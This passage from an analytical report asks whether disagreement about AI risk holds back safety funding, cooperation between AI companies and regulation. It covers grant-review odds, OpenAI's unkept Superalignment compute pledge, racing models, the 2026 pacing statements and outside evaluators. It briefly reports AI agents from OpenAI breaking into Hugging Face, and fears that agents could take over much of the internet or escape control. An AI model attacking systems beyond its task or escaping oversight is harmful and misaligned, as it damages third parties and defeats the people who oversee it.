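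Company spending is the hardest to count. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says in *We have no science of safe AI* that safety research gets only a fraction of the resources that go into making AI more capable. That is probably right, but frontier developers don't publish safety budgets that would let outsiders check it. The few figures they release cover single items. For example, Heath (2026) reports in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that OpenAI said in August 2026 its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. OpenAI doesn't monitor every model this way, so its total costs rise by less.

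Britain offers the best like-for-like comparison between spending on AI safety and spending on AI development. The government set aside £2 billion over four years for its plan to expand AI, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that £240 million of this, or 12%, goes to the AI Security Institute. Another part of the plan, a unit to build up Britain's own AI capacity, may receive up to £500 million. Over the same period the national research funder, UKRI, will put £1.6 billion directly into AI, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. Some of that may pay for safety research, so 12% is only a rough guide to the balance between safety and development.

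### Safety's share of research papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the most detailed count of publications, covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026. It used a language model to sort the papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The number classed as AI safety rose from 9 (0.3%) in 2019 to 999 (8.3%) in 2026. The 2026 figures cover only two of the conferences because the third had not yet taken place.

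This count is fairly narrow, because the team classified papers on fairness, truthfulness and general reliability separately. But it includes 457 papers on alignment training, about a fifth of the total. Companies would want much of that research anyway because it makes their products more useful, so the growth in papers overstates the growth in work that only a safety-minded researcher would do.

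Older counts used other definitions and a wider range of journals. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory put safety at 2% of AI research, as reported in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. The observatory acknowledges in *How we define AI safety tools* that the field has no accepted definition of safety research, so its staff wrote their own. Its database attributes 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 to American authors, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The conference study found 2,328 in eight years. Taking the numerator from one source and the denominator from another can therefore greatly overstate or understate the field's size.

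### Did money and papers follow opinion?

Researchers' support for safety work, the share of papers on safety, and funding have all increased, but at different times. If disagreement were holding the field back, we would expect papers and funding to increase as support did. Most of the shift in opinion had probably happened by 2019, when safety papers were still 0.3% of the total. Their share rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, when opinion barely changed. Coefficient Giving's commitments then grew about sixfold in two years.

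| | Researchers wanting more safety research | Safety's share of conference papers | Coefficient Giving's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest figure | 49% (2016) | 0.3% (2019) | $168M (2024) |
| Latest figure | 72% (2024) | 8.3% (2026) | over $1B expected (2026) |

Opinion could still have produced this pattern after a delay, since a student persuaded by the arguments in 2018 might not publish a safety paper until 2023. But ChatGPT's release in late 2022 explains the timing at least as well, because it drew attention to the subject and made clear that such models would soon be in use everywhere. Growth also doesn't rule out some loss of money and people, because the field might have grown faster if nobody had doubted its value.

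The head of AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving says it is spending more partly because rapid progress in AI, the rise of systems that write software, and the revenue growth of AI companies suggested that transformative AI might come sooner. The organisation also expects new donors to enter the field and wants grantees to be ready for them. These beliefs clearly affected the amount of money available, but they were held by a few people with a great deal to give, who did not have to wait for the profession to agree.

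American government funding depends even less on agreement about danger. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs CAISI, plans to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to its *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes overall. NIST justifies expanding CAISI as a way to speed up innovation and secure American dominance over foreign competitors, and the House members who asked for full funding also cited the need to keep the country's lead. Officials who dismiss talk of catastrophe can therefore still fund a centre that tests AI models, although they may want it to test for different things.

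### How grant review can turn doubt into rejection

Disagreement is more likely to matter when a committee decides on a single proposal. Suppose that five reviewers judge a proposal independently and each has a 30% chance of favouring it. If a majority must agree, the chance of funding is the chance that three, four or five of them are in favour:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

If one supporter is enough, the proposal fails only when all five reviewers reject it, which has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. It therefore gets the money about 83% of the time, which is five times as likely as under the first rule, even though the reviewers' opinions are the same.

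General support for safety research does not prevent this. Of the researchers surveyed, 72% want more safety research. If each reviewer had the same chance of favouring a project, a majority would approve it about 86% of the time. But reviewers vote on particular projects, and even people who all want safety work disagree about which kind to do. Support for a project that most reviewers consider the wrong kind can easily fall to 30%.

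The calculation also depends on reviewers judging independently. If all five share the same training and always reach the same verdict, the proposal has a 30% chance of approval under either rule.

Public agencies often ask several experts to score each proposal and then fund the proposals with the best average scores. This works much like a majority vote, and it puts projects that a few experts love and the rest dislike at a disadvantage. Private donors can act on less agreement. A typical grant from Coefficient Giving needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. It recently took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute meant to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

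At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn until 2026, about 40 people can each approve fast grants from their own budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. If all 40 considered a proposal independently and each had only a 5% chance of liking it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would like it, though few proposals will have 40 readers.

A grant to Timaeus, an AI safety research group, shows what this freedom can achieve. In August 2023, four people with their own budgets gave it $143,000 to get started. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), it later merged with Resolution, an alignment research organisation that has since received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund was raising money for more such grants and had reason to choose a success, so the case doesn't show how many similar grants failed.

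Lenient rules also let through more bad projects. Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of mistakenly favouring a worthless proposal. A majority would fund it less than 1% of the time, but a rule requiring only one supporter would fund it 41% of the time. If half of 200 proposals are good ones with 30% support and half are worthless, the majority rule funds about 16 good projects and one worthless one, while the lenient rule funds about 83 good ones and 41 worthless ones. Which rule is better depends on how much the good projects achieve and whether the bad ones do harm or merely waste money.

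Disagreement over potential harm blocked some grants in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process that year led to "backlash from some Evaluators" and delays, according to the head of the company that runs it, and some applications that evaluators had recommended did not go forward. The company asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposals whose likely good and harm were in dispute. The fund still recommended $63 million in that round, more than double the upper end of its own estimate, so any effect on the total must have been small compared with the donors' growing willingness to give.

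### The price of relying on a few donors

Donors who act on conviction keep the field funded when committees are sceptical, but they also make it depend on their judgement. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 54% of the philanthropic money that Manifund expects in 2026, down from about 72% in 2025. If Coefficient Giving changed its mind or lost its wealth, that share would be at risk. Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that this donor will be its only funder at first, though it hopes to find others.

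The funders are also less independent than they appear in the list. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz supply most of Coefficient Giving's money, and Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2026. If five funders decide independently and each has a 30% chance of backing an unusual idea, the chance that at least one backs it is 83%. If all five follow the same donor's taste, the chance drops to 30%. Disagreement among donors is useful here because a researcher turned down by one can try another.

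Some donors also have a stake in the companies they might want to criticise. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to be the second-largest funder in 2026, owns a large part of OpenAI. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI companies, but by default it donates its shares to a malaria charity so that they don't affect its policy work. Donors may also not give what they promise. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that the money had arrived.

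### Money or people?

If the field already has more money than it can use well, winning over sceptical donors would achieve little. A February 2026 survey offers some support for this idea. It covered people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders in the field, 59 of whom allowed the organisers to publish their answers. The organisers also summarised attendees' memos and reported broad agreement that talent, not funding, was the main limit on AI safety.

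The claim about talent comes from those memos and discussions, and the survey included no direct question about it. The organisers had also invited people who were already worried about AI. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, compared with 10% for a similar question in the latest survey of AI researchers. One critic guessed that the invited group represented only about 30% of thinking on the subject. Leaders of established organisations are also more likely to struggle with hiring than with money, and researchers who left the field after failing to win a grant were presumably not there to give their view.

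The answers do show how disagreement redirects money within the field. When respondents picked up to three areas that most deserved significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14, while advocacy and policy were near the top. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort on people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. Respondents leaned slightly against more effort on takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because those who expected human-level AI after 2032 wanted less. A grantmaker persuaded by either group would move money from one kind of safety work to another.

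Coefficient Giving also reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and says a shortage of its own staff is the main limit on its growth. But small applicants can still struggle to get money. Manifund describes a $1 million round in 2026 that attracted 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the money ran out after 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects received nothing from that round. Some may have found another donor, since a larger fund later imported applications from the round. Even in a field with $1.85 billion, a project can fail for lack of money if no funder has time to read its application.

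The decline of the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals, probably worsened that problem for a while. The fund made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024, but 20 in 2025, and it closed in 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work. By then BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had begun to fill the gap. It had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,000. Doubts about the value of safety work seem to have had little to do with either the closure or the recovery.

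Qualified people may be scarce simply because AI companies also want to hire them. Coefficient Giving funds higher salaries at some of its grantees so that they can compete for talent. But disagreement could also contribute to the shortage, because researchers may avoid the subject if they think their colleagues look down on it.

### Does the stigma persist?

David Krueger said in 2023 that talk of existential risk was taboo and could harm careers. He helped organise that year's statement on extinction, and told the Wall Street Journal that he wanted researchers to know they were "in good company". Such a taboo depends on what people think their colleagues believe. By then about 70% of surveyed researchers wanted more safety research, so someone who hid an interest in safety may have overestimated the opposition. But the survey defined safety broadly, and a professor who supported research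 on reliability could still have laughed at a student who worried about extinction.

Nobody appears to have measured whether safety researchers are less likely to get jobs or promotions than similar colleagues. The best indirect evidence comes from the conference papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* linked five of the nine safety papers from 2019 to a safety organisation or funder on its list, but only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that it could retrieve in full. Even if it missed some links, most of the growth came from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. They chose to work on safety and other machine-learning researchers accepted their papers, which would be surprising if safety research in general still damaged careers.

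Work closer to Krueger's concern is much rarer at these conferences. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are on interpretability, 34 study scheming and deception by AI systems, and nine study control, which means keeping a system safe even if it is trying to cause harm. Reviewers might still look down on scheming and control research, but these topics are also newer, and safety researchers publish much of their work as preprints and blog posts. It isn't possible to tell from the counts alone which of these explains the small number of papers.

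Working on AI safety also carries less financial risk than it did. BlueDot offers up to $200,000 to people who move into the field full-time. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement about slowing development, which so many would have been unlikely to do if speaking up still marked people as cranks. The stigma Krueger described has probably weakened a great deal for safety work in general, though it may survive in departments and companies where few people take the risk of extinction seriously.

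Employees can also stay silent for reasons unrelated to any disagreement with their colleagues. In 2024, staff leaving OpenAI had to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had earned if they criticised the company. Sam Altman said he had not known about the provision, and that the company had never enforced it and was changing the paperwork.

### When a company agrees but does not pay

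Companies have reasons to spend too little on safety even if nobody doubts its value. Suppose that $10 million of research would prevent $100 million of expected harm, but only $5 million of that harm would fall on the company funding the research. Society as a whole would gain a net $90 million, but the company would lose a net $5 million. If the company instead bought chips to train a better product, it could keep the resulting revenue.

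OpenAI's promise of computing power for alignment is a good test of whether agreement overcomes such incentives. In July 2023 the company set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI far smarter than people. OpenAI accepted in its announcement that such systems could pose an existential risk and that nobody knew how to control them, and it pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, so some of the company's most senior researchers believed in the work.

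*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20%. The team got much less in the regular quarterly budgets, and senior managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. It published research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the lack of computing power held up its more ambitious ideas. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

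Part of the trouble was that nobody had defined the promise. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most at the end. The announcement also said that many other teams would contribute, so the company could have argued that those teams' computing counted toward the promise.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share of the company's computing power might soon have become small, because the promise covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that this was 100 units, that the team received 5 units a year, and that the company's supply doubled every year. By the start of the fourth year, OpenAI would have 800 units, and the team's 5 would be about 0.6% of them.

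Leike resigned in May 2024, a few days after Sutskever announced his departure, and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people less than a year after making the promise, and moved the remaining members elsewhere in the company.

Leike's words support the obvious explanation, commercial pressure, but there may be others. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as head of the company in November 2023, and Altman soon returned. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips got worse afterwards, because the team had lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for it. Another source said the problems had existed from the start.

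Leike and the company's leaders may also have disagreed about methods. When Leike left, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they wanted to put more emphasis on testing the models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. They may have sincerely believed that this was the best safety work, or it may have been a convenient reason to favour work that also helped to ship products. Either way, the company's leaders had publicly agreed about the danger but still did not provide the computing power they had promised.

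OpenAI moved resources towards safety more readily after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the incident and early evidence of a new model's hacking skills had added urgency to its safety work. According to MTS's *OpenAI paces the frontier*, OpenAI researcher Aidan McLaughlin said that his job and those of many colleagues were increasingly shifting towards alignment. The company also accepted the extra cost of monitoring and paused some training.

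The incident probably changed minds inside OpenAI, so belief may have played a part in this too. But it also changed the company's incentives, because another breach could bring lawsuits or strict regulation against OpenAI itself. OpenAI has not published how much of its computing power now goes to alignment, so outsiders can't tell whether its current alignment team gets a larger share than the team it disbanded.

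## Does disagreement stop AI companies from cooperating?

OpenAI underfunded a safety team even though its leaders had endorsed the team's purpose, so agreement inside a company doesn't guarantee that the work gets done. Cooperation between companies is harder, because each also has to consider what its rivals will do. By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some of their work, but no companies had announced a common limit on the pace of AI development.

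### A race without any disagreement

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team can therefore improve its chance of winning by taking a bigger risk of disaster.

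Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the gain is εse/µ. The team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

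s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least as large as en, they choose complete safety.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams cared half as much about who won (e = 0.5), both would choose complete safety.

Information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. If the two teams know their own capabilities, or each other's, the chance of disaster at e = 1 rises from 50% to 67%. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts them to stay ahead.

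As in the prisoner's dilemma, the teams agree completely about the danger and race anyway. How dangerous the race is depends on the model's other assumptions. The model assumes that the winner takes everything and that being careful attracts no customers or staff, though Dario Amodei claims that Anthropic's responsible practices help it recruit. It also assumes that the teams act separately, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest that trust, mergers or agreements could prevent the worst outcomes.

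### Disagreement without a race

In the unilateralist's curse, by contrast, everyone wants what is best for all, and only their estimates of an action's value differ. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so, but it took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm.

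Suppose five companies each consider releasing an AI system that would do more harm than good. Its true value is −1, and each company's estimate of it contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each company then has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the release beneficial. The chance that all five avoid this mistake is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so there is a 58% chance that at least one releases the system.

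The same problem can block a good agreement that every company must sign. If the agreement has a true value of +1, each of the five companies has a 16% chance of judging it harmful, so there is a 58% chance that at least one refuses to sign. Disagreement can therefore block an agreement even when no company has a selfish motive.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this position should be slower to act alone. If four equally well-informed rivals have decided not to release a system, a company about to release one should ask what they noticed that it missed. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an online essay, points out that fully rational agents would already make this correction, so the curse is not an inevitable flaw of collective action. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects on more practical grounds that history does not clearly favour the three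 philosophers' principle, as they concede, and that some people who acted without general consent did a great deal of good.

The companies' mistakes, like grant reviewers' verdicts, may not be independent. If all five companies always made the same mistakes, the 58% figure would fall to 16%.

### Two companies with different beliefs

In the racing model, the parties share beliefs but have conflicting interests, and the reverse is true in the unilateralist's curse. Real companies probably have some conflict in both interests and beliefs. The following example, with invented numbers, includes both kinds of conflict.

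Two companies can each slow down or race. Each gets 5 if both slow down or both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. Each company that races also adds a probability p of a disaster in which each company loses 100.

Whatever its rival does, a company that races gains 5 in business and adds 100p to its own expected losses, so it will slow down by itself only if it believes p is at least 5%. If both companies believe p is 1%, both race, and each expects 5 minus a 2% chance of losing 100, or 3. Each would get 5 under a binding pact to slow down, so both would prefer the pact even though neither would slow down alone.

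The table shows what happens as their beliefs change. The last column gives the second company's expected payoffs, using its own estimate of p.

| First company's estimate of p | Second company's estimate of p | Without a pact | Does the second company gain by signing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | Both race | Yes (5 against 3) |
| 4% | 1% | Both race | Yes (5 against 3) |
| 8% | 1% | Only the second races | No (5 against 9) |
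| 8% | 4% | Only the second races | No (5 against 6) |
| 8% | 8% | Both slow down | No need for a pact |

Disagreement blocks the pact in the third and fourth rows. The first company is so worried that it will slow down anyway, so its rival can race alone and has no reason to sign. The first company can't persuade its rival by threatening to race, because it expects racing to leave it worse off (−11 instead of −8). It could offer money instead. A pact would leave it 13 better off and its rival 4 worse off, so both would gain from a payment of, say, 6. But a company that pays a competitor to hold back a product risks violating antitrust law, which protects competition.

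Whether the companies' estimates fall on opposite sides of the 5% threshold matters more than how far apart they are. Estimates of 8% and 4% prevent a pact, even though both companies are fairly worried, while estimates of 4% and 1% allow one.

Persuading one company that the danger is greater can therefore do harm or good. If a binding pact is available and the first company's estimate rises from 4% to 8%, the pact collapses and one company races when neither would have. If no binding pact is available, the same change helps, because one company races instead of two.

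Shared belief doesn't ensure a pact either. Two companies that both believe p is 1% still need a way to enforce the pact, since each would expect 9 if it cheated while the other kept its word. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports a similar worry from Amodei, who argues that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

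### Who agreed in 2026?

The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" were in roughly the same position as the two companies that both believe 1%. They worked for competing companies and shared a worry, but thought that none of those companies could slow down alone.

Some employees chose to leave. Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and usually longest stage in training a model. In a post on 9 September, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, *To slow down or not?*). Josh Engels had left Google DeepMind in August with similar fears. The day after Coxon's post, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, now saw a "meaningful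 risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

Three days after Coxon's post, Amodei published his call to slow down, giving two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and this process could outpace people's ability to control it. He also feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like those that had attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He did not give the resignation as a reason. He proposed that every frontier developer admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

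Sam Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI too. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, chief scientist at Google's parent company, Alphabet, said the essay pointed in the right direction but its details needed work, according to TimesLIVE. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed a deliberate pace.

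They agreed less than it seemed, because neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first concern, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Two companies could both keep a promise to "pace" development while doing entirely different things.

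Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown but not safety work. He argued that each company already has good reason to train its models safely, because nobody wants an AI agent that ignores instructions and companies can be sued if their models cause harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model from April to September for this reason. That delay was much longer than the one Anthropic later announced, although postponing a release is different from postponing training. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the delay was for safety and how much was because the product wasn't ready.

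Zuckerberg is claiming, in effect, that racing carelessly is unprofitable, so companies don't need a pact. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, but less convincing for rare disasters, because courts can't take more from a company than it owns, and Amodei was worried about hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers liability vital but not enough on its own.

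Jensen Huang of Nvidia also dismissed the need for new rules. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that he told an audience that a company that isn't confident in a product's safety should simply not release it. Huang's refusal would not by itself prevent a pact among the leading developers, since Nvidia mainly sells them chips. Meta's refusal might, if Meta used the slowdown to catch up. But Alberto thinks, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that other companies will struggle to reach them. If so, the two leaders could slow down for a while without Meta.

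The clearest difference in belief was between American and Chinese companies. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, suggested that Chinese developers may not yet have models advanced enough for them to perceive the risks that American companies report, and he thought they should keep building more powerful ones. A company that sees almost no danger has little to gain from a pact, particularly if monitoring it costs money.

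### Could one company simply stop?

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks companies exaggerate the extent to which they face a pure coordination problem. He told Reuters that they could stop unilaterally, according to the Czech technology site smartmania.cz. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who opposes new regulation, similarly accused the companies of demanding the rules they wanted in exchange for not building superintelligence, when they could just agree not to build it.

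In the two-company example, Irving is right about any company that shares his fears. He puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and a company should stop racing once it thinks its racing adds 5% to that chance. On this view, a company that races either doesn't believe its own warnings or is ignoring them.

That conclusion assumes that each company that races adds to the risk. Suppose instead that the chance of disaster is 50% whether one company races or both do. If its rival is racing, a company expects −45 if it races too and −50 if it slows down. It will race, however frightened it is, because slowing down alone prevents nothing. If its rival has slowed down, it expects 5 if it does the same and −40 if it races, so it will slow down. Two frightened companies in this position can therefore both slow down without a binding pact, as long as each knows that the other is doing so.

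The first version is more realistic for break-ins by a company's own agents, because each company that improves its containment removes some of the risk. The second is closer to describing a takeover by superintelligence, since one such system might be enough. Irving's argument is therefore stronger for the harms that have already happened than for the extinction he fears.

Amodei has reasons to keep developing AI besides competition with other American companies. He thinks a halt would be "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits would be great, and he believes developers can make it safe. Only the first of these reasons concerns a race. Zvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. His answer would show whether competition prevents Anthropic from stopping or whether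 Amodei himself thinks stopping is a mistake.

Anthropic's strategy is to lead the industry and persuade other companies to adopt safer practices. Amodei admits that this works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi objects that these practices are still badly inadequate, so improving them doesn't justify encouraging others to race. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about the strategy, because its merits depend on how much a careful leader changes its rivals' behaviour.

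### What the companies did by themselves

The companies did slow down somewhat without a pact. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face breach was part of a broader slowdown that also interrupted work on its next Astra model. At the end of November, Anthropic announced it had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

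A six-week delay is a real sacrifice if, as Amodei says, only a few months often separate the leading American companies. A company with a three-month lead would give up nearly half of it. But Anthropic was better placed than most to delay. Karpf noted in September that it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position may value a reputation for care. The day after the announcement, Gangwar (2026) was still asking, in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, whether any other company would do the same.

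These pauses show that the claim "no company can slow down alone" is too strong, but not that companies can slow down alone as much as they think necessary. OpenAI paused only after the breach had changed its incentives, and neither company committed to matching what the other did.

Anthropic's plans give a rough idea of how much competition holds it back. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own, less than a quarter as long. Disagreement about the danger can't explain the difference, because both waits come from the same people with the same view of the danger. Competition probably explains much of it. The comparison is imperfect because the 14 days are a trial that Anthropic may extend, and Amodei may be asking legislators for more than he expects to get.

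### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies could bring in outside evaluators sooner than they could carry out any other part of Amodei's plan, and the evaluators could also help with a later pact to slow down. If each company will slow down only when it knows its rivals have, it needs someone trustworthy to check.

The first company Anthropic picked for in-house AI safety evaluation was Accenture, a large consulting firm. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years and that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for meaningfully independent evaluators who have no other significant business with the developers and accept no payment that depends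 on their findings.

METR, the non-profit organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, got better terms in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff received office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what they cover. Another evaluator, SecureBio, is checking the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has more limited access and needs approval before it publishes.

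The six METR evaluators are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other developers. For the same reason, the six work apart from METR colleagues who have other projects with the company. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, to protect trade secrets.

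In December, Zvi credited both companies for letting evaluators in but said neither was giving them the full employee-like access it had promised. He blamed the cost and nuisance of protecting intellectual property. If he is right, competition limited even the step that Amodei and Altman had publicly agreed on.

Evaluators could also make a race worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk rises when teams learn how capable their rivals are. A report that reassures competitors about a company's precautions might also reveal that the company is about to overtake them. This is a reason to let evaluators publish their safety findings while keeping technical details private, which is roughly METR's arrangement.

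Progress by early December was uneven:

| Measure | What Amodei proposed | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier developer | METR had broad but incomplete access at Anthropic, and OpenAI had promised similar access |
| Delay before a new model helps build its successors | 60 to 90 days, required by law | Anthropic planned to try 14 days |
| Slower development | Common limits for companies in democratic countries | OpenAI and Anthropic had paused separately, without a common limit |

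### Was antitrust law the obstacle?

A shared limit on AI development faces a legal problem that the other measures avoid. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, restricts agreements between competitors. Lawyers at Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as one to restrict output or innovation. Existing exemptions, such as the one for cooperative research, give only partial protection. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

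Antitrust law doesn't prevent a company from pausing on its own, admitting evaluators or waiting 90 days before using a new model in research. Altman said OpenAI didn't need an exemption or new legislation to start giving the public more confidence in its safety. The law is therefore a poor excuse for not taking those steps, though it is a more plausible reason why companies haven't agreed on a joint limit.

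The law also has a sensible purpose here. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect established companies from new competitors, who couldn't afford to comply with burdensome rules. The two-company example illustrates why enforcers should be suspicious. Suppose that slowing down together also saves each company 2 in computing costs, so that a pact is worth 7 to each. A company that sees no danger would expect 5 from a race and 7 from the pact, so it would sign. Enforcers therefore couldn't infer from its signature whether it cared about safety, and its customers would be left with worse products.

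Anthropic's unilateral decision to delay a model is some evidence against this suspicion, because a company that wanted only cartel profits would wait for its rivals to slow down too. But good motives would not remove the legal risk or protect customers from an agreement that went further than safety required. A government could reduce both problems by setting the limit itself, or by approving and supervising a narrow agreement.

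Competition, antitrust law and the lack of a shared definition of "pacing" seem to be bigger obstacles to a joint limit between Anthropic and OpenAI than disagreement about whether the danger is real. The heads of both companies had publicly agreed since September that it was, yet each company still acted separately. Fewer than three months had passed, though, and even willing companies might need longer to negotiate such a complicated agreement. If Congress granted an antitrust exemption and the two companies still signed nothing, something other than antitrust law would have to be stopping them. Disagreement about the danger matters more for an agreement that has to include Meta or Chinese developers.

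## Does disagreement delay government action?

A law could do what Anthropic and OpenAI have not managed by themselves, because it would bind both at once, along with any rival that refused to join a pact. Disagreement among experts might delay such a law by making voters less willing to support it or by giving officials a reason to wait. Psychologists have studied the effect on voters for years, mostly in the case of climate change. The evidence about officials comes mainly from individual decisions and the reasons officials gave for them.

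### From expert agreement to public support

Few voters can judge for themselves whether an AI system might escape its developers' control, so many rely on what they think the experts believe. The gateway belief model, which psychologists developed to explain attitudes to climate change, describes how this could affect policy. According to the model, people who learn that more scientists agree than they had supposed become more convinced that the problem is real and more worried about it, which makes them more willing to support action. Campaigners try to start this process by telling people how many experts agree, which is called consensus messaging.

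Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) reported the model's first experimental test in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*. They questioned 1,104 Americans before and after showing most of them a message about the agreement among climate scientists. The message raised people's estimates of that agreement by 12.8 percentage points compared with a control group.

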